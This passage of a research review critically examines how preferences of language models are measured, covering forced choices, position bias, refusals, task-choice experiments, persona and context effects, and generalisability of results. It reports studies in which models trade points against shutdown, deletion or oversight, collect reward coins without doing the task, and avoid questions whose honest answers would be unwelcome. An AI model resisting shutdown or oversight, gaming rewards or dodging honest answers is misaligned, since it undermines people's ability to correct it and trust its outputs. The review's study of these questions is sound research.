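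If the model always answers "A", averaging the two orders gives 50 per cent for each option, which the team takes as indifference. They found that scales fitted to averaged answers predicted held-out choices much better than scales fitted to answers from one order. This is a good reason to average, but it doesn't show that the bias reflects indifference. Averaging would improve the scale just as well if the model had a fixed tendency to answer "A", unrelated to the options. Such a tendency would also decide only the close choices, as in the car example.

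Averaging can also hide differences between options. Suppose a model answers "A" in both orders when the car is compared with $2,000, and does the same with $5,000. The averages make both sums appear equal in value to the car, although the model would surely choose $5,000 over $2,000. The model may place a definite value on the car that its answers don't show because the bias is too strong. Researchers could look for it in the probabilities of the two letters, which may change with the sum even when the answer doesn't.

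Researchers therefore need to report the results for each order as well as the average. Position bias could create a dip in Ajayi and colleagues' study. If a model chose one version over the alligator in both orders, but chose the next version in only one, the curve would fall from 100 to 50 per cent.

### When a model would rather decline

Mazeika and colleagues take more decisive answers as a sign that a model's preferences are becoming complete. But a model that is allowed to answer only "A" or "B" will pick one even when it has no basis for comparing the options. If a model would normally refuse to say whose life is worth more, its forced answer may reflect a slight association between words, yet it counts the same as any other answer on the scale.

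Some models may still refuse to choose. Ajayi and colleagues left out replies from which they could not extract a choice. If a model declined eight times out of 20 and chose the ladder version in nine of the other 12 replies, its curve would show 75 per cent, the same as for a model that chose it 15 times out of 20. Researchers could distinguish the two models by reporting refusals separately.

Researchers could also offer a "neither" option, but developers train many models to avoid sensitive comparisons, so a model might choose it for that reason. Another test is to make one of the two outcomes slightly better, which should settle the choice if the model is truly indifferent. If the model still has no clear preference after several improvements, it probably can't compare the two outcomes, or is ignoring the difference.

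A model can also refuse on principle. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a utility scale can represent absolute moral rules only with infinite values. A forced-choice test would still produce finite values for a model with a firm rule against ranking lives, and an exchange rate calculated from them would describe a trade the model might never make.

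## Language models that must carry out or pay for their choices

Some economists infer a revealed preference only from choices that have consequences for the chooser, and researchers disagree about what counts as a consequence for a language model. In *Alignment Revisited*, Gu, Wang and Han (2025) count a model's choice in any concrete situation as a revealed preference. They asked models general questions, such as whether it is morally acceptable to sacrifice one life to save five, and put each question in ten wordings. They then described specific situations, such as a driverless car that will hit five pedestrians unless it swerves into someone else, and measured how far the models' choices departed from the principle they had endorsed. If a model endorses a principle in 90 per cent of its general answers but follows it in 50 per cent of the situations, the deviation is 0.4. Over 23 general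 questions, the average deviation was 0.371 for GPT-4.1 and 0.355 for Gemini 2.0 Flash.

Part of this gap probably comes from comparing different questions. In one set, the model says whether people in general put looks above money when choosing a partner, and then plays a man called Peter who must choose between two women. Its view of what people do doesn't commit it to any choice as Peter. In another, the model says whether language models should avoid gender stereotypes, and then must call a nurse "she" or "he", with no neutral option. Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) compared stated and revealed preferences in 24 models and also warn that forced choices mix preferences with side effects of the method.

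In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang and colleagues raise the more basic objection that these situations are still hypothetical, and the letter the model picks has no consequences. In their own experiments, a model chose between two tasks on the first line of its reply and then had to do the one it had chosen. They compare this to the incentive-compatible procedures economists use with people, with the task itself as the stake.

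The comparison with economics experiments is only partly right, because economists know in advance that people want money, while nobody knows whether it matters to a model which list it sorts. Still, the model then has to do the task it chose, so the results at least describe how it would behave if a user let it pick its own work.

### Dull tasks, free time and unwelcome answers

Wang and colleagues tested 20 models from ten developers. In the first experiment, each model chose between two versions of the same task, one twice as long as the other. The three tedious kinds of task were converting temperatures, sorting words alphabetically and writing Roman numerals. The other three kinds were creative, such as writing metaphors or crossword clues. A model that simply liked short answers would pick the shorter version equally often for both kinds. The team therefore measured how much more often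 each model picked the shorter version for tedious tasks than for creative tasks that needed about the same amount of text.

Most models avoided the longer version more when the task was tedious than when it was creative, and more capable models generally showed a larger difference. Among the nine models that always reason before answering, the difference correlated at 0.83 with a general index of capability. Among the nine that did not reason, the correlation was 0.58, which could be chance (p = 0.10). Tedium may not be the cause, because every tedious task had checkable answers and the creative tasks did not. A model that had learned to avoid mistakes could also choose to convert 80 temperatures rather than 160, without preferring to write fewer metaphors.

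In the second experiment, models chose which of two questions to answer. The team took 180 real questions from the website Quora, in nine categories, and added 20 that it called "leisure" questions. To make these, it let the models write about anything they liked and had another model work backwards from the results to questions that might have prompted them. The team then fitted a Bradley-Terry model with a term for position bias and reported the results as Elo scores, a scale best known from chess ratings. The chance of choosing an option over one that scores D points lower is

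P = 1 / (1 + 10^(−D/400)).

A lead of 200 points therefore means a 76 per cent chance of being chosen, and a lead of 600 means 97 per cent.

For most models, the gap between the most and least preferred categories was more than 600 points. Leisure questions came first for nearly every model, often by hundreds of points, followed by requests to explain a concept or fix a problem. Requests for recommendations and ethical judgments scored low with all 20 models. Wang and colleagues find the leisure result surprising, since developers train models to help people with practical problems. But leisure questions may not be a distinct category. The paper's example asks what is so special about fungi that scientists are only now discovering "all this cool stuff" about them, which is a request to explain a concept. In addition, a model wrote every leisure question, and models may favour text that resembles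 their own.

Each model also rated a larger set of questions on 15 features, including how likely the person asking was to find an honest answer unwelcome. A high rating on this feature lowered a question's score by 310 points on average, so a model would choose that question over an otherwise similar one with a low rating only about 14 per cent of the time. Wang and colleagues call this "covert sycophancy", because the model avoids giving an unwelcome answer by choosing another question, where older models would have flattered the user. However, the experiment shows only which of two questions a model chooses. Users usually ask one question at a time, and the experiment doesn't show that models answer less honestly when the honest answer to that question is unwelcome.

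The third experiment used work tasks from 44 occupations, and the team cut off each answer after 300 tokens to save money. The models did not know this would happen, so it shouldn't have affected their choices. They tended to prefer professional, scientific and technical work to real estate and retail, but they agreed with each other less about sectors of work than about categories of question (the median rank correlation between two models was 0.53 for sectors and 0.79 for categories).

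The models' free choices also depended on the setting. The team asked each model for 20 essays on any subject. Another model labelled 84 per cent of the essays "contemplative", and memory was the most common theme. The models differed much more when they had free time with a computer and web access. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tended to draw mathematical patterns, while GPT-5.4 read astronomy news. From the essays alone, an experimenter would have concluded that the models had similar preferences.

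### Circular choices and capability

More capable models made fewer circular choices between questions, with a correlation of −0.67 between capability and the rate of intransitive triples. This may be partly because more capable models also had stronger preferences (a correlation of 0.51), and a model that chooses more decisively will produce fewer circles by accident.

Position bias also produces circles, and in some models it was very large. On the work tasks, Llama 3.3 70B favoured the first option by 964 points, or odds of about 257 to 1. Wang and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis without the models whose bias was 200 points or more. For the questions, the correlation weakened to −0.60 among the 14 remaining models, and the rank correlation, which is less sensitive to extreme values, was no longer statistically significant. For the work tasks, the correlation among the 13 remaining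 models was only −0.25, which could easily be due to chance.

The team still considers the unfiltered results more representative, because circular choices are incoherent whether they come from position bias or from inconsistent values. That reasoning is fair for predicting whether someone could exploit a model. It is less convincing as a way to find out whether more capable models have more orderly preferences between tasks, since this score, like held-out accuracy, can improve just because position bias fades. The evidence on that question is suggestive from Quora and very weak from the work tasks.

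### Points against pain

In *Can LLMs make trade-offs involving stipulated pain and pleasure states?*, Keeling, Street and colleagues (2024) adapted the trade-off tests that biologists use on animals such as hermit crabs. Nine models, all now superseded, played a game in which they picked 1, 2 or 3 and received that many points. The researchers told the models to maximise points, but also that picking 3 would bring a momentary feeling of pain, rated from 1 to 10. In a second version, they said picking 2 would bring pleasure. They ran each version 50 times. When neither pain nor pleasure was mentioned, every model picked 3 every time.

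To find where a model switched, they fitted a curve to its choices,

P(choosing 3) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(β₀ + β₁x))),

where x is the intensity of the pain. The probability is one half when x = −β₀/β₁. If β₀ is 6 and β₁ is −1.5, for example, the model switches at an intensity of 4.

GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Command R+ mostly took the points when the pain was mild and gave up a point when it was severe. Gemini 1.5 Pro and PaLM 2 avoided pain at every intensity. Claude 3.5 Sonnet never gave up points for pleasure. When Keeling and colleagues described pain in words instead of numbers, Command R+ avoided "extremely intense" pain but went back to taking the points when the pain was "excruciating". They suspect that it did not rank the words correctly by intensity.

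Keeling and colleagues think that safety training explains some of the rigid choices. Claude 3 Opus often refused to play when the pain was extremely intense, and in one reply it said it would not encourage self-harm "even hypothetically". The prompt also creates a conflict between following the user's instruction and avoiding harm, both of which the model has learned to do. A switch at an intensity of 4 may show where one outweighs the other, without the model having any aversion to pain of its own. Keeling and colleagues do not claim that the models feel anything. They suggest that some models represent how strongly pain and pleasure motivate people, and may use this to imitate human choices without being motivated themselves.

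### Points against shutdown

In *Beyond Mimicry*, Mikaelson, Shiller and Clatterbuck (2025) replaced pain with six categories of consequences for the model. In five of them, picking 3 might bring a penalty: a period of shutdown, less computing power, restricted capabilities, human oversight or a chance of deletion. In the sixth, picking 2 earned free time. They tested eight models on each category, making 48 combinations, and used 11 intensities, including zero.

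A trade-off counted as coherent if it was statistically significant, reasonably large, and went in only one direction as the intensity rose. Five of the 48 combinations (10.4 per cent) were coherent, 17 showed weaker trade-offs, and 26 (54.2 per cent) showed none. Three of the five coherent cases involved deletion. Claude Opus 4.1 took the third point only when the chance of deletion was zero, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took it until the chance reached 50 per cent.

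The models may also have chosen consistently in the other combinations. A model that takes three points however long the shutdown is consistent, but this test records no trade-off. In 14 of the 26 combinations without a trade-off, the model's choices did not change at all with the intensity. The standard was also strict about choices that did change. GPT-4o's choices changed completely as the risk of deletion rose, but the team classed this as weak because the change did not go steadily in one direction.

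Only Gemini 2.5 Pro's response to restricted capabilities changed smoothly enough to reach the top tier, and this result needs checking too. The prompt printed in the paper for this category described zero as "no shutdown time" and ten as the longest shutdown imaginable, wording that seems to be left over from another version. Gemini may therefore have been responding to the threat of shutdown.

A model might avoid shutdown only because shutdown would stop it from earning more points. To test this, Mikaelson and colleagues told the models that they were playing the final round. Gemini 2.5 Pro's choices hardly changed, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 became more cautious, although neither had future points to protect. GPT-5's response to restricted capabilities was no longer statistically significant, which the team takes as partial support for the points explanation. But the estimated effect shrank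 only from −0.20 to −0.16, and the team collected only ten answers at each intensity, down from 50, so the smaller sample alone could explain the loss of significance.

None of these threats was real, because the researchers could not shut the models down or give them free time. These games also measure stated preferences, by the standard Wang and colleagues apply to Gu's driverless car.

### Letters in four rooms

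In *Probing the Preferences of a Language Model*, Tagliabue and Dung (2025) placed models in an environment where their choices had at least some effect on what they read and wrote next. The researchers first asked three Claude models, hundreds of times, what they would like to talk about. Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 most often mentioned consciousness and understanding, while Claude Sonnet 3.7 preferred subjects such as AI and creativity.

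Each model then explored four virtual rooms, each with 20 letters to read and answer. One room had letters about the model's favourite subjects. The other three had coding problems, repetitive tasks and criticism of the model. Every session began with a tour, so the model knew what each room contained. After the tour, entering a room cost coins in some sessions, from 2 for the critical letters to 20 for the favourite subjects. In others, it earned coins, from 2 for the favourite subjects to 20 for the critical letters. The table gives the average number of letters each model read per session, first those about its favourite subjects and then the critical ones.

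| Model | Free entry | Favourite room costs most | Critical room pays most |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | 4.6, 2.0 | 6.0, 4.0 | 3.6, 3.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 9.8, 2.3 | 3.8, 3.6 | 2.5, 4.6 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | about 2.6, 2.4 | 3.3, 2.8 | 2.3, 5.8 |

When entry was free, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 behaved much as their earlier answers predicted, but Sonnet 3.7 showed no real preference. Rewards disrupted the pattern more than costs did. Some models went in and out of the critical room to collect coins without reading anything.

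The coins are a poor measure of how much the models wanted to read the letters. They had no use, so a model gave up nothing by spending them and gained nothing by collecting them. A model also paid only to enter a room and could then read as many letters as it liked, though Sonnet 4 did not seem to understand this. The sessions with free entry are better evidence. For two of the models, stated preferences predicted choices made in a quite different format, though there were only ten sessions per model.

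### Whether the preferences predict anything else

If a measured preference is a lasting disposition, it should help predict behaviour outside the test. Slama, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this in *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?*. Models' preferences matched their donation advice and which requests they refused, but had mixed or no effects on how well they performed tasks.

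*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* looked more closely at performance. Zhou and Ackerman fitted a utility scale to the choices of each of seven models, then asked the models to write essays, summaries of grant proposals, reports on technical incidents and translations for a competition. They told each model that if its entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, such as saving a number of people from a terminal illness. In each pair of prompts, one outcome came from the top third of that model's scale and the other from the bottom third. Three AI judges then compared the two pieces of writing without knowing which outcome each was written for.

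Across 8,400 pairs, the writing for the preferred outcome won 51.2 per cent of the time, excluding ties. That is not clearly different from chance. None of the 28 combinations of model and task showed a reliable benefit. Larger differences in utility did not help, nor did letting the models reason before writing the essays.

The models could improve their writing, and the judges could detect the improvement. Responses written after a plea to make a strong effort won 76.8 per cent of comparisons, with a clear benefit in 25 of the 28 combinations. Responses won 61.2 per cent when the prompt called the model "world-class" instead of "skilled". When success would fund something harmful, responses won only 40.5 per cent of comparisons against those written with no sponsor.

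Zhou and Ackerman conclude that the choices do not reflect desires that motivate a model as they would motivate an animal. The result is strong evidence against a large effect on effort, though an effect of two or three percentage points remains possible. It is weaker evidence against preferences in general. A judge may prefer one charity to another and still mark essays with equal care for both, and developers have good reason to train models to work equally well for any acceptable cause. The stakes may also have seemed unreal. In a forum discussion of the paper, *do llms have desires*, one reader pointed out that it is hard to design a realistic task in which lives depend on an essay competition. The reply was that a more explicit prompt would also reveal to the models what the researchers wanted to see.

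Measuring effort by persistence rather than quality gave a different result. In *Value Leakage* (2026), a model had to keep trying to send a donation, and how long it persisted depended on who would receive the money. The researchers capped each run at 300 turns, which cut short 106 of Gemini 3.1 Pro's 850 runs, mostly for the recipients it tried hardest to reach, so the true differences may be larger. Persistence may be easier to influence than quality because the model must repeatedly decide whether to continue, and each decision is a choice about the donation itself.

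Models' answers to questions about their preferences can also fail to predict their choices in games. *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* compares models' choices in games with predictions based on their answers to direct questions. The researchers used only the final round of each game, so that planning ahead could not explain a difference. The predictions were most consistently wrong about how much money the models themselves would end up with. Errors about the other player's money and the environment varied by game and model.

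### What developers report, and models that leave

Anthropic publishes reports called system cards about its new Claude models, and some include tests of the models' task preferences. Wang and colleagues describe results from the cards for Claude 4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Mythos. These results relate the models' choices to how harmless, helpful, difficult and urgent a task is, and how much agency it involves. In its tests of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic found a strong preference against harmful tasks.

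A developer can test a model before release and compare versions unavailable outside the company. But Anthropic trains Claude to be helpful and to avoid harm, so a preference against harmful tasks is partly a sign that the training worked. The tests also cover only one family of models and a few features. They could have detected an aversion to sorting words, for example, only if someone had thought to look for it.

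A model can act on a preference more directly by leaving a conversation, because this ends the task. Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 4 tended to end harmful conversations in simulations when it could. In August 2025, the company gave Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its chat service for rare, extreme cases such as persistent abuse, partly out of concern for the models' possible welfare. Anthropic told the models to leave only as a last resort, so how often they end real conversations depends on this instruction as well as on any preference.

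*The LLM Has Left The Chat* (2025) covers more models and three ways of leaving a conversation: calling a tool, writing a set phrase, or answering a question about whether to go on. In continuations of real conversations, models left between 0.28 and 32 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the method, so a single figure for how often a model wants to leave would mean little. A model's rate of refusing requests did not predict how often it left, which suggests that leaving was not just another form of refusal.

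### A trained character

All these results could come from a model playing the character its developer trained it to play. An assistant that avoids harm would probably turn down harmful tasks, leave abusive conversations and write worse essays for a bad cause. This would also explain why telling a model that it is a world-class essayist improved its writing, while the prospect of saving lives did not.

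Training affects what models say about themselves even more directly. Tagliabue and Dung also tried to give models a questionnaire about their wellbeing, but most of the commercial models they tested refused 80 to 100 per cent of the time. They point out that if developers reward a model for denying that it has feelings, its denials are not evidence that it has none. The same applies if developers reward a model for claiming to have feelings.

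Wang and colleagues argue that training a helpful assistant does not explain all their findings, because users want help with tedious work and a character designed to please them should not avoid it. This is a reasonable argument against the simplest version of the explanation, but a character can have traits that nobody intended. Models learn from text in which people complain about dull work and computers wonder whether they are conscious, and some of this may carry over to the assistant. To find out, researchers would need to test the same models before assistant training, which Wang and colleagues could not do.

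Researchers can also study a model's preferences by examining its internal activity. A summary published by MATS, a research programme that trains people to work on AI safety, describes a probe, a simple statistical tool that reads this activity. Researchers trained the probe on the choices of the helpful assistant, but it also predicted the choices of very different characters played by the same model, including an evil one whose preferences tended to be the opposite of the assistant's. The researchers could change these characters' choices by altering the activity that the probe had identified.

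The model therefore seems to use much the same mechanisms to represent any character's preferences, while the character determines what those preferences are. A trained character's disposition to choose still counts as a preference and can help predict what the assistant will do, but it may last only as long as the model keeps playing that character.

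## Language models asked the same thing in different contexts and formats

If a language model's preferences belong to the character it is playing, they may change whenever the prompt changes that character, even slightly. Researchers test this by asking the same question with different wording, in a different answer format or as part of a different task. The meaning of a changed answer depends on which of these they varied.

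Some changes to a question should not affect a model's choice, such as swapping the order of two options or labelling them X and Y instead of A and B. If the choice does change, the answer from one format is poor evidence of a preference.

Other changes might reasonably affect a model's choices, as the weather affects pigs' choice of straw. If a model chooses differently when writing a school essay than when writing a news article, it may have an orderly preference that depends on the task. Researchers can still predict its choices, but only if they measure them in the right deployment context, meaning the task the model is doing when it chooses.

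The line between the two kinds of change is not always clear. *How many prompts, models, and runs?* (2026), a tutorial on the reliability of models' ratings, treats a paraphrase that adds a criterion as a different instrument rather than a rewording of the old one. Letting a model reason before it answers is also hard to classify, because it looks like a change of format but gives the model more text to work from when it chooses.

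### Scales, labels and a neutral option

In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell gave 180 questions from international opinion surveys to five models, all now superseded. They reversed the order of the answer scale, or had the models reply with an answer's number instead of its text. On a scale from 0 to 1, these changes often moved the models' answers by more than 0.114, the standard deviation between the answers of people in different countries. A researcher could therefore find that a model's opinions resemble those of one country, then find that they resemble those of another after reversing the scale.

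In another experiment, the models rated pairs of job application letters that GPT-4o had rewritten to express opposite values, such as individualism and collectivism. The experiment covered six such contrasts, with 100 pairs of letters for each. Ratings changed significantly for at least three of the six contrasts when the models rated the letters separately instead of together, when the scale had a different number of points, and when the models had to give reasons first.

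Khan and colleagues also treat a change in the model's role as trivial. For three of the contrasts, ratings depended on whether the model answered as a hiring manager, a job applicant or a career coach. But an applicant and an employer can reasonably look for different things in a letter, so this result is weaker evidence of instability than the others.

The team then retested the original forced-choice study's finding that GPT-4o valued lives in some countries above lives in others. They paired 11 countries and asked for ratings on a four-point scale with no midpoint, and GPT-4o again favoured some countries. When they added a midpoint, it answered "No preference" for every pair.

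Khan and colleagues conclude that such answers are largely a product of the format. That may be too strong, because the two results are compatible. Someone who says she likes two drinks equally may still pick one 60 per cent of the time if she has to choose, and GPT-4o's developer may have trained it to give the neutral answer. But a forced choice is a poor guide to what GPT-4o will say when it can decline to rank people.

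The answer format also affects how strongly newer models seem to prefer one task to another. GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5 chose between pairs of tasks from a set of 12, one of which was to do nothing. They replied either in free text or in a structured format that allowed only the two options. The same tasks ranked above and below doing nothing in both formats, but the strength of the preferences sometimes differed greatly. In free text, the models often refused to choose between two tasks they disliked and also had room to reason, so the format may have changed the ratings in more than one way.

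Changes in context and format affect some models more than others. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026), 30 models chose between short-term and long-term options in eight framings. The share of long-term choices varied by more than 20 percentage points between framings in some models and barely changed in others.

*Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions* (Huang and Diggans, 2026) reports more reassuring results. Nine open models generated preferences about air travel, restaurants and consumer products. The results were robust to changes in wording, order and temperature, and depended more on the choice of model than on the wording of the prompt. This is consistent with Khan and colleagues' findings, because rewording a question is a milder change than replacing its answer scale.

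### Five kinds of writing

*LLMs Contain Multitudes* reports a much larger experiment on deployment context, with more than 1.2 million choices by five models. Four versions of the prompt began by telling the model that it was writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video blog script, then gave it two options and told it to write the piece and state its choice. A fifth, neutral version gave only the question. The models could write up to 768 tokens of reasoning before choosing, and the team presented every pair of options in both orders.

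In the first part, the models compared 15 countries on four matters of taste, such as which has "better vibes", and two matters of fact, democracy and life expectancy. For each model and question, the team compared the choices made in each pair of contexts. Of these 300 comparisons, 37 per cent showed a significant difference, compared with about 5 per cent expected by chance.

To check whether any change to the prompt would have this effect, the team reworded the prompts for one model, Llama 3.3 70B. For that model, rewording produced significant differences in 10 per cent of comparisons and changing the temperature did so in 5 per cent, compared with 37 per cent for changing the context. All five models ranked countries in the Global South higher than usual in video scripts, and those in the Global North higher than usual with the neutral prompt. An audit that used only the neutral prompt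 would therefore have exaggerated any general preference for the North.

In the second part, the models chose between 50 outcomes, most of them similar to those in the original forced-choice study. The team fitted a separate Thurstone scale for each model and context, with "no change" fixed at zero. The order of the outcomes was broadly the same across contexts, with an average rank correlation of 0.96. But the outcomes ranged from a nuclear war to a cure for Alzheimer's disease, so even models with quite different values would produce similar rankings.

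Finer distinctions were less stable. When writing a school essay, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing an AI system from copying and modifying itself above preventing one death in a given world region for six of the seven regions. It did so for two regions when writing a video script and for none in the other contexts. Across the models, 60.8 per cent of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least one pair of contexts. That share is high partly because each outcome was compared across ten pairs of contexts. Of all the individual comparisons, 21.9 per cent were significant.

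The team defined the exchange rate between two outcomes as the ratio of their utilities. If preventing a death has a utility of 2 and receiving $1 million has a utility of 1, the rate is 2. If the utilities are 3 and 1 in another context, the rate there is 3, which is 1.5 times as high. For each pair of outcomes, the team divided the largest of the five rates by the smallest. The table gives each model's median result and its share of significant differences on the country questions.

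| Model | Country comparisons that differed | Largest exchange rate divided by smallest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 1.69 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 37% | 2.15 |
| Qwen3 30B | 35% | 2.33 |
| Mistral Small 4 | 33% | 2.49 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 55% | 3.68 |

The average of the five medians is 2.47. Part of this must be noise, since the largest of five measurements would exceed the smallest even if the true rate stayed the same. If each measurement typically missed the true rate by 20 per cent, the largest would usually be about 1.6 times the smallest. The rewording and temperature checks covered only the country questions, so the factor for five versions of a single context is unknown. When the team compared two contexts at a time, the rate typically changed by a factor of 1.55.

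Qwen3's median factor fell from 2.33 to 1.36 when it had to answer without reasoning. While reasoning, a model may work out what would suit the piece it is writing, which would increase the effect of context. But reasoning can't be the only cause, because Llama 3.3 70B showed significant differences in 41 of 60 comparisons on the country questions without reasoning and in 22 with it. The count was higher without reasoning partly because the model's immediate answers were more consistent between the two orders.

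It is harder to tell whose preference these choices express. A model writing a video script is writing words for someone else to read aloud, and may choose whatever it expects that person to say. The team acknowledges that it did not separate changes in a model's own preferences from changes in its guesses about what the user wants. The distinction hardly matters for predicting what a model will write, but it is central to whether the model has a stable preference of its own, so this experiment can't settle that question.

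### Personas, and updates for someone else

Changing a model's persona should change its choices, since a villain would prefer different tasks from a helpful assistant. Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) report the full results of the probe research described earlier in *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*. They measured the preferences of the open model Gemma 3 27B among 6,000 tasks, first as the default assistant and then as six personas, including a mathematician, a slacker and a sadist.

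The correlations between the personas' utilities ranged from −0.27 to 0.51, and the sadist's correlated with the assistant's at −0.15. The correlations were low partly because the team left out personas whose preferences were too similar to another's. The prompts also described which tasks each persona liked. In the mathematician's prompt, for example, the persona would always rather solve one hard problem than write a thousand words of prose. The result therefore shows how thoroughly a prompt can replace a model's usual preferences, but not how easily they drift in ordinary use.

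In a small check of the default assistant, the same team added the sentence "You are a helpful assistant" to the prompt and measured the model's preferences among 200 tasks again. The new utilities had a correlation of 0.975 with the original ones, so stating the assistant's default role barely changed its preferences.

The probe trained on the assistant's choices predicted the prompted sadist's utilities with a correlation of only 0.24, explaining about 6 per cent of their variation. When the team instead trained a larger model, Qwen3.5 122B, to be a sadist, probes barely transferred between the sadist and the assistant. Personas created by a prompt may therefore share some of the assistant's internal mechanisms for preferences, while those created by further training may not.

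*The Assistant's Ideal Self* (Yazan, 2026) tested subtler changes. Four models compared two qualities at a time from a list of 32, including honesty, self-understanding and pride, and chose which one a future update should improve. Yazan varied whether improving one quality would reduce the other, whether the update was for the model or for another AI assistant, and whether the model or its developers should choose. This gave eight framings, each covering all 496 pairs. In the basic version, honesty won 84 per cent of its comparisons on average and pride won 10 per cent.

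Yazan then changed one feature at a time and compared each quality's win rate with its win rate in the basic version. The rate changed significantly in 26 of the 384 comparisons, and 16 of those changes came from giving the update to another assistant. Pride, for example, won 18 per cent of its comparisons when Claude Sonnet 5 chose for itself and 37 per cent when it chose for another assistant. People also want things for others that they don't want for themselves, so this difference isn't inconsistent.

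The evidence that the other rankings are stable is weaker. For Claude Sonnet 5 and Qwen3.8 27B, nearly half of the clear choices reversed when the two qualities swapped places. Yazan counted these pairs as ties, which pulls every win rate towards 50 per cent. With so many ties, the test could easily have missed real effects of framing.

### Five instruments for the same outcomes

Research teams have measured models' preferences with quite different instruments and reached conflicting conclusions, but they also used different models and different outcomes. Hung (2026), in *How much of a measured AI preference is the model*, kept the models and outcomes the same and varied only the instrument. The 15 outcomes included shutdown, deletion of the model's weights (the numbers that make it up), human oversight, repetitive work and leaving a distressing conversation. Eight models faced each outcome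 five times with each of five instruments:

- a forced choice between two outcomes;
- a game in which earning more points brings a consequence, with its intensity given in numbers;
- the same kind of game, with the intensity described in words;
- a direct question about the rate at which the model would trade one outcome for another;
- a question about which of two outcomes the model would choose if asked.

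Hung analysed the answers with generalisability theory, which psychologists developed for tests of people. It divides the variation among several conditions of measurement, called facets, such as the examiner, the questions and the day, whereas a retest correlation treats everything that changes between two measurements as a single kind of error. *Modern applications of cross-classified random effects models in social and behavioral research* explains that a facet is random if researchers want to generalise beyond the levels they used. Hung treats the instrument as random because researchers measuring a preference usually want a result that holds with other instruments too.

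Suppose GPT scores higher than Gemini on aversion to repetitive work. The difference counts as stable if it appears with every instrument. If it appears in forced choices but disappears or reverses in the points games, it counts as dependent on the instrument. The table breaks down the variation in scores.

| Source of variation | Share |
|---|---|
| Preferences that the models share, whatever the instrument | 17.9% |
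| Preferences that the models share, but that change with the instrument | 29.7% |
| Differences between models, whatever the instrument | 2.7% |
| Differences between models that change with the instrument | 18.6% |
| Differences between repeats of the same question | 31.1% |

The headline result uses only the two rows about differences between models. With the unrounded variances, the share that changes with the instrument is

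0.1963 / (0.1963 + 0.0279) = 0.876,

or 87.6 per cent. Noise alone would produce a figure above zero, so Hung simulated 200 experiments of the same size in which the instrument had no effect. The share averaged 27.8 per cent in these simulations and never exceeded 44.2, so noise is an unlikely explanation.

The same variances show how well an experiment would identify what is distinctive about a model's preferences. With n instruments and r repeats of each, the generalisability coefficient is

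G = V_model / (V_model + V_instrument/n + V_repeats/(nr)),

where V_model is the variance from stable differences between models (0.0279), V_instrument is the variance from differences that change with the instrument (0.1963), and V_repeats is the variance between repeats (0.3279). Like a retest correlation, G is 1 for a perfect measurement. It was 0.35 for Hung's design, and would be 0.05 for one instrument used once. Doubling the repeats to ten would raise it only to 0.38, while doubling the instruments would raise it to 0.52. Reaching 0.80 would take about 38 instruments. With just one, even unlimited repeats could not raise G above 0.12.

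Hung also averaged the scores of all eight models and compared the resulting rankings of the outcomes. Rankings from similar instruments correlated strongly, at 0.99 between forced choices and predictions of those choices, and at 0.86 between the two points games. But forced choices correlated at 0.01 with the game that used numbers and at −0.29 with the game that used words. With only 15 outcomes, the true value of the 0.01 correlation could be anywhere between about −0.5 and 0.5, so some agreement is possible. Still, the pattern resembles the one in people, whose scores on different risk tasks barely correlate.

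### How far to trust the 87.6 per cent

The main analysis needed a score in every cell, and only five of the eight models had complete scores. Hermes 3 often produced unusable answers or ran out of space, and Llama 3.1 70B also left gaps. Claude Opus 4.8 refused 18 per cent of the time and answered zero to every scorable trading question. The remaining five, GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.1 Pro, GLM-5.2, Kimi K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, had similar preferences overall, with correlations between 0.62 and 0.95. Claude's correlations with them ranged from 0.13 to 0.54. Dropping the most unusual models may have removed some of the stable differences the study was meant to detect, though missing answers also made those models' scores less reliable.

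The scoring may also distort the result. To compare instruments with different units, Hung rescaled each model's scores on each instrument to the same average and spread. This magnifies tiny differences when a model answers almost everything the same way, as Gemini did when it answered "zero" to 96 per cent of the trading questions. But the result doesn't depend on Gemini or on those questions alone. Leaving out any one model, any one instrument or a group of four outcomes gave figures between 77.7 and 93.4 per cent.

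None of the five instruments required a model to carry out its choice. Hung designed a behavioural task but did not build it in time, so the study can't show whether models' statements predict what they do. The study also used only one deployment context, so it can't show whether context matters more or less than the instrument.

Hung also can't rule out a scoring error in the points game that used words. The original version covered only unpleasant outcomes, so Hung had to write the wording for pleasant ones, and reversed scores could explain the correlation of −0.29. A complete reversal seems unlikely, because correcting it would turn the agreement of 0.86 with the other points game into −0.86, but an error limited to the pleasant outcomes remains possible. Without this game, the correlation of 0.01 would still suggest that different kinds of instrument disagree.

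The 87.6 per cent figure leaves out preferences that the models share, which is its most important limit. If every model disliked shutdown equally with every instrument, that preference would be perfectly dependable but would add nothing to either number in the calculation. When the shared preferences in Hung's table are included, about 70 per cent of the variation, excluding differences between repeats, changes with the instrument. The instrument therefore still matters a great deal, but less than the original figure suggests. G is 0.35 for what sets a model apart from other models and about 0.65 for its whole ranking, for which about 11 instruments would be enough to reach 0.80.

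Among single outcomes, the results for human oversight were the most dependable, with a coefficient of 0.89, followed by criticism at 0.77 and the properties of a successor model at 0.75. These coefficients mean that the five models differed from one another in much the same way with every instrument. Here too, they don't show whether any model wants oversight or objects to it.

Four outcomes had a coefficient of zero: deletion of the model's weights, loss of memory between conversations, less computing power and leaving a distressing conversation. Two of these matter in practice, because Anthropic has promised to keep the weights of its retired models and lets some Claude models end abusive conversations. The models differed more on deletion than on any other outcome, but which of them seemed to mind it most depended on the instrument. So the zero for deletion, at least, didn't come from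 all the models having the same firm preference, which could also have produced it.
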